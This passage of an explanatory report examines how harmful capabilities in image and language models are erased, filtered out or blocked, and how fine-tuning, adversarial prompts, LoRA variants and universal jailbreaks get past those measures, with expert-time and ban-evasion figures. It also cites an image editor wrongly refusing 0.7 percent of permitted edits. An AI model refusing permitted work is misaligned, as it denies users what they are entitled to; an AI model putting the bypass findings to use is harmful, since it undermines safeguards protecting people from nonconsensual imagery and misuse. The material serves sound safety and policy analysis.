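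Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the altered model withstand fine-tuning. ResAlign, a 2025 method for image models, estimates during the erasure how later fine-tuning would change the weights, and adjusts them so that the concept should stay suppressed. *Erased but Recoverable*, by Li and Xiong's team, proposes a different method called SHACE. Cross-attention layers contain many parallel units called heads. When users customise a model, some heads barely change, and after an erasure these heads tend to drift back towards their original behaviour. SHACE identifies 30 stable heads, leaves them unchanged, and erases the concept in the rest of the network. It also uses TICoE's way of describing the concept.

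The table shows the share of prompts that produced the erased concept before and after the models learned to draw the dog. "Adversarial" prompts were optimised by a program to get past the erasure.

| | Nudity, plain prompts | Nudity, adversarial | Guns, plain prompts | Guns, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Erasing | 2% → 30% | 12% → 77% | 0% → 14% | 10% → 48% |
| ResAlign | 12% → 14% | 38% → 38% | 4% → 8% | 36% → 56% |
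| SHACE | 2% → 6% | 14% → 26% | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |

Adding pictures made the initial erasure much better than ESD's or UCE's, but did little to make it last. This was clearer still when Li and colleagues ran SHACE without protecting any heads, which left mainly the text-and-image part. Before the dog training, this version drew guns 0 percent of the time with plain prompts and 4 percent with adversarial ones, the best adversarial result of any version. Afterwards, the rates were 34 and 44 percent. A more precise description of the concept evidently didn't remove the model's ability to draw it.

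ResAlign and SHACE held up far better, and SHACE did little harm to other uses. A model treated with SHACE learned the dog about as well as an unaltered model did, and after 600 steps instead of 200 its rate for guns with plain prompts was still only 8 percent. The explanation that SHACE works because it protects the most stable heads is less convincing. When Li and colleagues protected 30 randomly chosen heads, or the 30 least stable ones, the rate after the dog training was 4 percent, no worse than with the 30 most stable. So with plain prompts, protecting some heads seems to help, whichever they are. The choice of heads did matter for adversarial prompts, but most of that difference was there before the dog training.

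None of this shows that the concept was removed, because teaching a model about a dog is a mild test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor similar methods can generally guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone deliberately retrains the model on it. Calculating a relearning ratio requires that kind of retraining and a comparison model, and their experiments include neither.

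Tamper resistance also makes the ratio harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger point out that relearning speed is a poor test of methods designed to make fine-tuning slower or harder, since a model can relearn slowly while the information is still in its weights. Such a model could score close to 1 until somebody found an easier way to retrain it. An easier way is more likely to exist for this model than for one that lacks the knowledge, so testers should try several kinds of fine-tuning. With adversarial prompts, for example, ResAlign's rate for guns stayed at 36 percent under one common kind of fine-tuning but rose to 48 percent under two less common ones.

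In distillation, engineers train a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the unlearned model, the teacher. The student starts from random weights, so it can't inherit anything that remains in the teacher's weights but never affects its outputs. If the teacher suppresses a skill very reliably, the student should learn to match those outputs while acquiring little of the skill itself. In principle, this turns good suppression into something close to removal, and the relearning ratio should move towards 1.

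However, the student also copies any unwanted content the teacher still produces. ESD-u produced exposed body parts on 134 of 4,703 test prompts, so a student trained on such pictures would learn some nudity. The student would also draw other concepts less well, because the erasure damaged the teacher's ability to draw them. Training a fresh network also takes far longer than UCE, which takes a minute. Engineers can save computing by keeping some of the old weights, but they risk keeping more of the hidden skill as they keep more of the weights.

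## Leaving the capability out of training

Distillation starts with a model that has already learned the unwanted material. Data filtering removes that material before training, so the model never learns from it. A model trained this way scores 1 by the yardstick, so data filtering comes closest to making the capability truly absent.

Filtering the training data only works before a model is trained. Deleting pictures from the training set does nothing to a model that has already learned from them, because their influence is spread across weights that the model also uses for everything else. The company has to train a new model and replace the old one at every access point. According to Gandikota and colleagues, training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered pictures took 150,000 hours of graphics-card time. A company with 6,250 cards could do that in a day, but choosing the data and then tuning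 and testing a modern model takes far longer. A block that appears within days of a scandal is therefore very unlikely to be data filtering, unless the company already had a replacement model ready.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, OpenAI filtered its training data cautiously because it considers adding data to a model later much easier than making the model forget something.

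### Filtering pictures

OpenAI trained its 2022 image generator, DALL·E 2, on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. That was too many for people to check, so OpenAI used classifiers to find and remove the violent and sexual ones. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that without this filtering, the model would learn to draw explicit pictures on request and might even return some for innocent prompts.

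The filters removed about 5 percent of the pictures, many of them harmless. To measure the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, one with the filters and one without. The filtered version produced much less explicit content but was also more biased. Women appear in a disproportionate share of the pictures that such filters flag as sexual, so removing those pictures leaves fewer women in the training data. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for the next model and relied more on narrow ones for the most explicit material. It then needed an output classifier to catch racy pictures the model could still generate.

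Stability AI filtered the training data more strictly for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. A classifier estimated the probability that each picture was unsafe, and the company dropped every picture that scored above 0.1. Users soon complained that the model drew people badly. Stability AI acknowledged that the filter had drastically cut the number of people in the data, although the model had improved at buildings and landscapes. Within two weeks the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with the threshold raised to 0.98, so that the filter dropped only pictures that the classifier rated almost certain to be unsafe. Users also complained that the model had become worse at imitating artists, but that probably had more to do with a new component for interpreting prompts.

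Even the strict filter didn't get rid of nudity. When Gandikota and colleagues ran their nudity test on version 2.0, the detector counted 417 pictures with exposed body parts, about half as many as for the older, unfiltered model but three times as many as for that model after ESD. Erasure therefore worked better than filtering on ordinary prompts. But fine-tuning can easily reverse ESD, and this test doesn't measure that.

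### What a filter leaves behind

Some unwanted material always gets past the filter. If 1 percent of a billion pictures are explicit and the classifier catches 98 percent of them, the model still trains on 200,000 explicit pictures. Lowering the classifier's threshold would catch more of them, but it would also discard more beach photos, paintings and medical drawings.

In text, unwanted material often appears in documents about something else. Shilov and colleagues trained one of their Wikipedia models without the articles labelled as biology but left in neighbouring subjects such as medicine. It relearned biology in 325 steps, compared with 350 for the model trained without those subjects too. It had evidently learned only a little biology from the neighbouring articles.

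A model can also combine things from its training data into something that wasn't there. The first version of DALL·E, for example, became known for drawing an armchair in the shape of an avocado. An image generator trained without nudes still learns about faces, skin, swimwear and the shapes of bodies under clothes. If it generates a nude, the anatomy may be wrong, but a plausible image can be enough to humiliate someone. Filtering nudity out of the training data, like erasing it from a trained model, would also leave the model able to put a person in a bikini.

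Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, measured how much of a missing subject a model can pick up from the rest of its training. They trained small language models on children's stories, filtering out some topics. A model trained without stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65 percent of its training, because continuing such a story mostly takes general English. On specialised subjects such as nuclear physics, filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones as model size grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They suggest that larger models owe more of their progress on a subject to material specifically about it, which filtered models never see.

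### Deep Ignorance

One of the largest public tests of data filtering concerns text about biological weapons. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. One learned from unfiltered text and the others from filtered versions. The full filter has two stages:

1. A program looks in each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in. More than 90 percent pass at this stage.
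2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores the rest, and the program removes those above a threshold.

Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train a model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. Using the classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed there to 5 percent. But Shilov and colleagues point out that when the classifier was set to catch 98 percent of the hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

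O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model can beat random guessing on it without any knowledge of biology, because always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right rather than 25 percent. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On the 868 questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, but not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles activations for hazardous text. Filtering caused no visible loss on subjects other than biology.

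The main advantage of filtering was resistance to fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods applied to a finished model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. This is the same kind of test as teaching an image generator to draw a dog, and the filtered models passed it because they had no hidden knowledge for the training to uncover.

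In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training. The run took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, and anyone who could do that could continue for longer at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training material to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP texts and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. A model can therefore score 1 by the yardstick and still be fairly cheap to teach for somebody who has the right texts.

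Filtered models can also use hazardous material that a user supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when the testers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Face swaps pose a similar problem for an image service, because the user supplies the nude picture.

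O'Brien and colleagues also tried to go beyond filtering by training models on hazardous biology papers that another language model had rewritten with errors. This often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering may not work as well for other kinds of content. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not against general tendencies such as rudeness. Undressing a person in a photo doesn't require precise facts, and much of what a model needs to do it appears in millions of permitted pictures. Filtering would therefore probably work less well against this ability than it did against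 biology knowledge.

### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied data filtering to a skill rather than a body of facts. Its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company didn't want to publish weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks.

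Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports Moonshot's finding that the model's hacking skill had grown steadily during the later stages of training. The company traced this growth to security-related text in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, allowing three attempts at each.

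The released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new model gained 47.7 points over the old one with the cuts and 57.2 without them, so about five sixths of the improvement didn't depend on the material that Moonshot removed. The cuts doubled the share of failed tasks from 9.5 to 19 percent, but a model that solves four out of five tasks has clearly not lost the skill.

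Exploiting a software flaw is largely a programming task. It involves understanding unfamiliar code, working out how a program will react to unexpected input, and writing and testing more code. A model that gets better at programming will get better at all of this, even without security exercises. To remove the skill completely, Moonshot might have had to remove much of the model's programming ability, which is what most people want the model for. Undressing people in photos depends on permitted image editing in much the same way.

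The comparison doesn't show how a model trained without any hacking material would score. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Filtering out hacking material from the start of K3's training might have lowered the score further.

### Confining a skill to removable weights

In ordinary training, each example can change any of the model's weights, so knowledge of one subject ends up mixed with everything else. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed controlling where the knowledge is stored. For each example, the training program calculates how to change each weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, so that examples of an unwanted subject affect only a chosen part of the network. After training, an engineer deletes that part.

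The version that Shilov and colleagues used to remove biology treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights.
- For some of the other text, the program switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- The remaining text, which may contain some unlabelled biology, can change all the weights.

The reserved part was 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other units in each layer. The method needed about 5 percent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

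Reserving some weights for an unwanted subject and deleting them after training works better than filtering when some of the material is unlabelled. Once the reserved weights specialise in the subject, unlabelled text about it mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject and 144 million tokens of it left unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 percent as much. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

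Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a separate module to the network for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The company can switch modules on or off for each user, so a vaccine laboratory could have the virology module while the public version does not. In models with 800 million weights, removing a module worked about as well as training a separate model without that subject, and GRAM used a fifth of the computing needed to train five such models. When half of the training data had no labels, a model with its modules removed predicted text on the missing subjects as well as an ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training. The figure for a filtered model was 85 percent, meaning that filtering left more of the ability in place.

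GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but that test used only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues warn that when an unwanted skill overlaps heavily with wanted ones, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method". Nobody has shown that the ability to undress people in photos can be confined to a module that a company could delete without damaging the rest of its photo editor.

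Both methods have to be in place when training begins. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on finished models. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to every layer, trains the model to handle hazardous text with them, and then removes them. They then use RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations, to deal with the hazardous capability left in the rest of the model.

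The table shows scores on the WMDP-Bio test before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions. Guessing would score 25 percent.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% → 84.0% | 83.4% → 84.5% | 78.9% → 78.8% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| REX | 32.4% → 42.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

REX looks far more durable than RMU here, but the comparison is uneven. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU models as a user would receive them. With REX, they put the extra experts back before fine-tuning and removed them afterwards, which also removed any hazardous knowledge those experts had absorbed. The result is useful to a company that wants to keep training its model before release. It doesn't show what happens when someone downloads the finished model and fine-tunes it, because that model no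 longer has the extra experts.

The cleanup with RMU also accounted for much of the reduction. On Intern-S2, cutting out the experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6. The results for RMU alone show how easily fine-tuning can undo RMU's share of the reduction.

### Adding the skill to an open-weight model

Even a perfect filter can't stop someone who has the weights from teaching the model what its makers left out. People usually do this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Changing a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights directly means adjusting a million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, for example one of 1,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 1,000, which together have only 16,000 numbers. The result is a small file that anyone with the same base model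 can load.

Teaching a filtered model the missing capability may be expensive, but only one person has to do it. If that person publishes the retrained model, everyone else can download it, so the cost of retraining matters less for most users.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted such files on two large hosting sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. They found almost 35,000 variants of image generators made to imitate identifiable people, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of these variants, 96 percent targeted women. Some imitated global celebrities and others imitated Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many had descriptions or labels that suggested sexual use. Making one could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

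The count covers files and downloads, so it doesn't measure how many sexual pictures people made, and some of the variants may have produced only ordinary portraits. But it does show that filtering famous people out of the training data has limits, since a user can add a face that wasn't in the data, including a private person's. If the base model can't draw nudity, the user can load a second variant that adds that ability.

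Most of the variants were on Civitai. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the site banned all models and pictures that imitate real people, whether sexual or not. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had already uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Neither site can delete the copies people have downloaded.

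## What a block that can be bypassed still achieves

Nearly every block leaves somebody able to get the content. It can still prevent most of the harm if the people who want the content usually give up early. How many give up depends on friction, the cost that a block adds to each harmful output:

friction = cost per harmful output with the block − cost per harmful output without it

Friction is the extra money, time, skill or risk of getting caught that a block adds to each success, counting failed attempts. Suppose an attempt takes one minute and always works on an unprotected image editor. If a block lets 2 percent of attempts through, each success takes 50 minutes on average, so the friction is 49 minutes. Friction can be low even when the first success took a lot of work. An expert may need a week to find a jailbreak, but if it then works every time, each later picture takes one minute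 again.

A block that can be bypassed still puts off casual users, slows down determined ones, and gives the company more chances to catch people, because every failed attempt can leave a record. The first two effects can differ greatly in size. In an invented example, 10,000 people each want one forbidden picture, and 2 percent of attempts get through.

| How long they keep trying | People | Pictures without the block | Pictures with the block |
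|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 9,000 | 9,000 | 180 |
| Up to 10 attempts | 900 | 900 | 165 |
| Until it works | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 445 |

The block prevents about 96 percent of the pictures, even though the model can still draw all of them. The 100 most persistent people still get every picture they want. The 96 percent figure depends heavily on the invented group sizes, which a company could replace with real ones from its logs.

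### Retries, limits and bans

The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for each attempt. If p is 0.02, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so someone who tries 50 times has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A company that advertises a block as 98 percent effective and a user who says it's easy to beat can both be right.

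This assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 2 percent came from one wording in 50 that always works, repeating a failed wording would achieve nothing, and the user would have to vary the request. Real systems probably fall in between.

With a limit of five attempts a day, the 50 attempts take ten days instead of an hour, but the odds of success stay the same. A ban does more because it prevents further attempts. The table is for a user who stops after one success and otherwise continues until banned.

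| When the company bans an account | Chance of a success before the ban | Average number of accounts per success |
|---|---|---|
| After 50 blocked requests | 64% | 1.6 |
| After 10 blocked requests | 18% | 5.5 |
| After 3 blocked requests | 6% | 17 |
| At random, after one blocked request in 10 | 17% | 5.9 |

The last row uses the formula p ÷ (p + (1 − p)r), where r is the chance that a blocked request leads to a ban. Each attempt succeeds, gets the user banned or changes nothing, and only the first two outcomes affect the result.

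A user who opens a new account after every ban still needs 50 attempts on average, so the ban adds only the money and time spent on new accounts. If each account requires a 30-dollar subscription, the ten-request rule raises the average price of a first success from 30 dollars to about 164. If accounts are free and anonymous, the rule adds a few minutes. In January, The Verge's reporter could use Grok's website without an account, so an account ban would not have applied.

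Strict bans would also remove legitimate users. One of the image editors that Yang and colleagues tested wrongly refused 0.7 percent of permitted edits to ordinary photos. At that rate, a user making 500 such edits would be wrongly blocked 3.5 times on average. A ban after three blocked requests would remove about two thirds of these users, while a ban after ten would remove about one in 300. Counting only the blocked requests within a short period would spare most legitimate users, but also anyone patient enough to spread out their attempts to bypass the block.

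A milder response is to make the block stricter for accounts that have repeatedly triggered it, much as OpenAI does for accounts it considers higher-risk. If the chance of getting past the block drops from 2 percent to 0.5 percent per attempt after ten blocked requests, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ × 0.995⁴⁰, or about 33 percent instead of 64 percent. A wrongly flagged user keeps the account but gets more refusals.

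Friction can also depend on who the user is. Anthropic expects to block high-risk hacking tasks in Claude Fable 5 until it is better able to limit access to only known good actors. For an image service, the equivalent would be a verified account for a swimwear shop.

### How long experts need

The best public measurements of how much effort a bypass takes come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, often with the companies' cooperation. Its testers pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. They count a jailbreak as successful if it produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

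The first two rows of the table come from the Institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The Institute had not published a second by late November 2026. The comparison between subjects comes from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the Institute's researchers. The Decoder reported the test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| System tested | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
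|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| A leading model released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| Comparison by subject, December 2025 | Biological misuse | 5 hours |
| The same comparison | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |

By the time of the report, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The one for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

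The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours is a real obstacle for attackers. The testers bypassed the first model's safeguards using a weakness that was already public, but they had to develop a new method for the second, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The UK government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which is generous because the two models are unnamed and some of the difference may be between companies rather than over time. The Institute warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and subjects one measures. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

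How much a company invests in its defences seems to matter more than how capable its model is. In a public competition that the Institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on hard science questions accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Biology has the strongest defences partly because several companies built extra monitoring for it, and the Institute suggests that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to defend. On that reasoning, undressing is a hard subject to defend. None of the times in the table are for pictures of real people, so they can't be used as estimates for an image editor.

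These hours measure the time one person spends finding a jailbreak, which others can then use. If a thousand people use a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the search took about 25 seconds per user. The UK AI Security Institute publishes no comparable series on how long jailbreaks keep working. Expert hours may also become a worse measure of how hard jailbreaks are to find, since in February 2026 the Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

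Companies sometimes dispute that a reported bypass counts. Anthropic rejected a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, saying that some of the outputs had not come from that model and the rest contained only publicly available general information, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content. This review is weaker evidence than surviving a deliberate test, because it could find only misuse that the company was able to recognise.

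A block adds much less friction when a model's weights are open. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Data filtering may help. The Institute tested it on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

### Where blocked users go

Someone who is blocked on one system may go to another. Websites and apps dedicated to undressing people in photos existed for years before Grok's image editor. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, estimated in July 2025 that 85 of these sites drew a combined average of 18.5 million visitors a month. People with some technical skill can also download a fine-tuned variant of an open-weight image generator and run it at home.

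A block prevents less harm when some users move to another system, but this rarely cancels its benefit. Let d be the share of blocked users who move, and k the ratio of the harm they do there to the harm they would have done on the blocked system. Total harm falls if d × k is less than 1. If 200 of 1,000 blocked users move to an undressing service and each does twice as much harm there, because the pictures are more explicit, total harm falls by 60 percent. If 600 move, it rises by 20 percent.

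Nobody knows the value of d for Grok, because there is no prominent published count of visits to undressing services before and after xAI's restrictions in January 2026. Malaysia's suspension of Grok from 11 to 23 January would be a good natural test. A researcher could check whether visits from Malaysia to such services rose during the suspension and fell afterwards.

Evidence from other closures suggests that committed users, at least, move elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* examined the effects of the May 2025 closure of MrDeepfakes, then one of the best-known sites for sharing such material. About a week before the closure, the US Congress had passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent. On three other forums, requests for sexual deepfakes and posts of them increased relative to other kinds of pornography there. The law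 and the closure came too close together to separate their effects, and the comparison covers people who already used such forums. It also measures sharing, which can increase without anyone generating more pictures.

After Civitai banned models that imitate real people, known uploads of the banned models to Hugging Face equaled about one-seventh of the number the Oxford researchers had counted across the two sites. A substantial share of the models moved, but far from all of them. The later total may be higher, however, and a single popular file can serve thousands of people.

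Both cases involve people who had already gone looking for a specialist site. A free tool on a large social network reaches many who had not, and it may create demand of its own. On X, a user could reply to a woman's photograph with a short request, and Grok would post the result where she and everyone else could see it. Unlike a private undressing site, this showed onlookers that the tool could make such images and which words to use. It also gave the user an immediate audience, which matters to somebody who wants to humiliate the person pictured.

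The timing supports this argument. Undressing services were available throughout 2025, but requests to undress women became routine on X within weeks of xAI opening image editing to all users. Some of these users had probably switched from a paid service to a free one, but it's unlikely that most had, because the requests spread suddenly and many users made them in public, under their own accounts. So the fall in Grok's public output after January probably reflects at least some pictures that nobody made anywhere else. The number is unknown because the public account's records don't show what its former users did in private.

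### What EU law requires

European Union lawmakers have accepted that a block can let some content through. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act. They have applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material.

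A company that offers a system capable of this breaks the law only in one of two cases:

- Generating such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

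The first case covers dedicated undressing services. The second covers general products such as Grok and ChatGPT, and requires them to make such pictures harder to produce. According to the regulation's explanatory recitals, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to make these pictures. The recitals list acceptable safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. A company can therefore comply while the capability stays in the weights.

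Because the EU test includes the word "reproducible", a single success that nobody can repeat would probably not meet it, though one video was enough for the Amsterdam court to doubt xAI's claim that Grok could no longer make such content.

The standard changed during the negotiations. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, and the Council, which represents the member governments, first introduced one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament's position that month would have exempted systems with "effective" safety measures. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* summarises the May agreement, which instead exempted systems with "reasonable" ones. A measure can be reasonable and still fail, so this change favoured the companies. The final text partly reverses the change by adding "adequate" and "reliably prevent". Under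 the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, including when users try foreseeable ways around them.

This leaves the standard undefined, because neither the article nor the recitals give a miss rate, a number of attempts or a test. A company can't work out in advance whether letting through 0.5 percent of adversarial requests is low enough. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so the ban took effect before companies had a final version. But a fixed percentage would also be a problem, because the rate depends so much on who chooses the requests. Comparing a system with the state of the art is more workable. If three competing products decline every plain request and a fourth fulfils most of them, a regulator doesn't need a fixed percentage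 to judge the fourth inadequate. But the comparison gives little protection if the whole industry's safeguards are weak.

For open-weight models, much depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Deleting a safety checker that runs as a separate step presumably doesn't count. It is less clear whether loading or training a fine-tuned variant that adds nudity does. The recitals call only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, and cite open-source releases as an example.

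The ban also doesn't cover everything in the scandal that prompted it. It covers realistic pictures that expose the genitals, buttocks or female breasts, or that show explicit sexual activity. The recitals exclude partly nude pictures that reveal none of these. This provision therefore wouldn't prohibit many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January, or editing a picture to remove a headscarf, although other laws may apply to both.

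The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes 500 million euros. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower, so an undressing service with an annual turnover of 1 million euros would risk at most 70,000 euros, less than a month's revenue. The fines put much more pressure on large general-purpose products than on the specialist services their blocked users might turn to.

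Companies and others that use AI professionally, which the AI Act calls deployers, break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. Someone who uses AI for personal reasons isn't a deployer, so a teenager who uses it to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo falls under criminal law instead.

### Anthropic's decision to hold models back

Sometimes a developer decides that it can't yet add enough friction. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models until its safeguards against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Amodei also disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic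 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic's decision is more significant because it had some of the best-tested filters in the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse a system for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on what safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Safeguards that were sufficient for one model may be too weak for a more capable one, because each successful bypass is worth more to an attacker and can do more damage. A filter that takes an expert 30 hours to bypass may be acceptable if the attacker gains only a partial answer to a chemistry question, but not if the attacker gains a working attack on a hospital's computers.

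Anthropic could have released the new models with a wider safety margin, as it did with Fable 5, but that would have blocked more legitimate work. Withholding a model is the extreme case of this tradeoff, since it prevents both misuse and legitimate use by the public.

How much the delay achieves depends partly on how soon others release models with the same ability. The Trends Report uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time that strong defences can provide for people to repair software and governments to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and common. In July 2026 the Institute found that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A company that holds back its strongest model may therefore give people and governments months to prepare, but probably not years. For undressing, that time passed long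 ago, because anyone with a good home computer can already download what they need.
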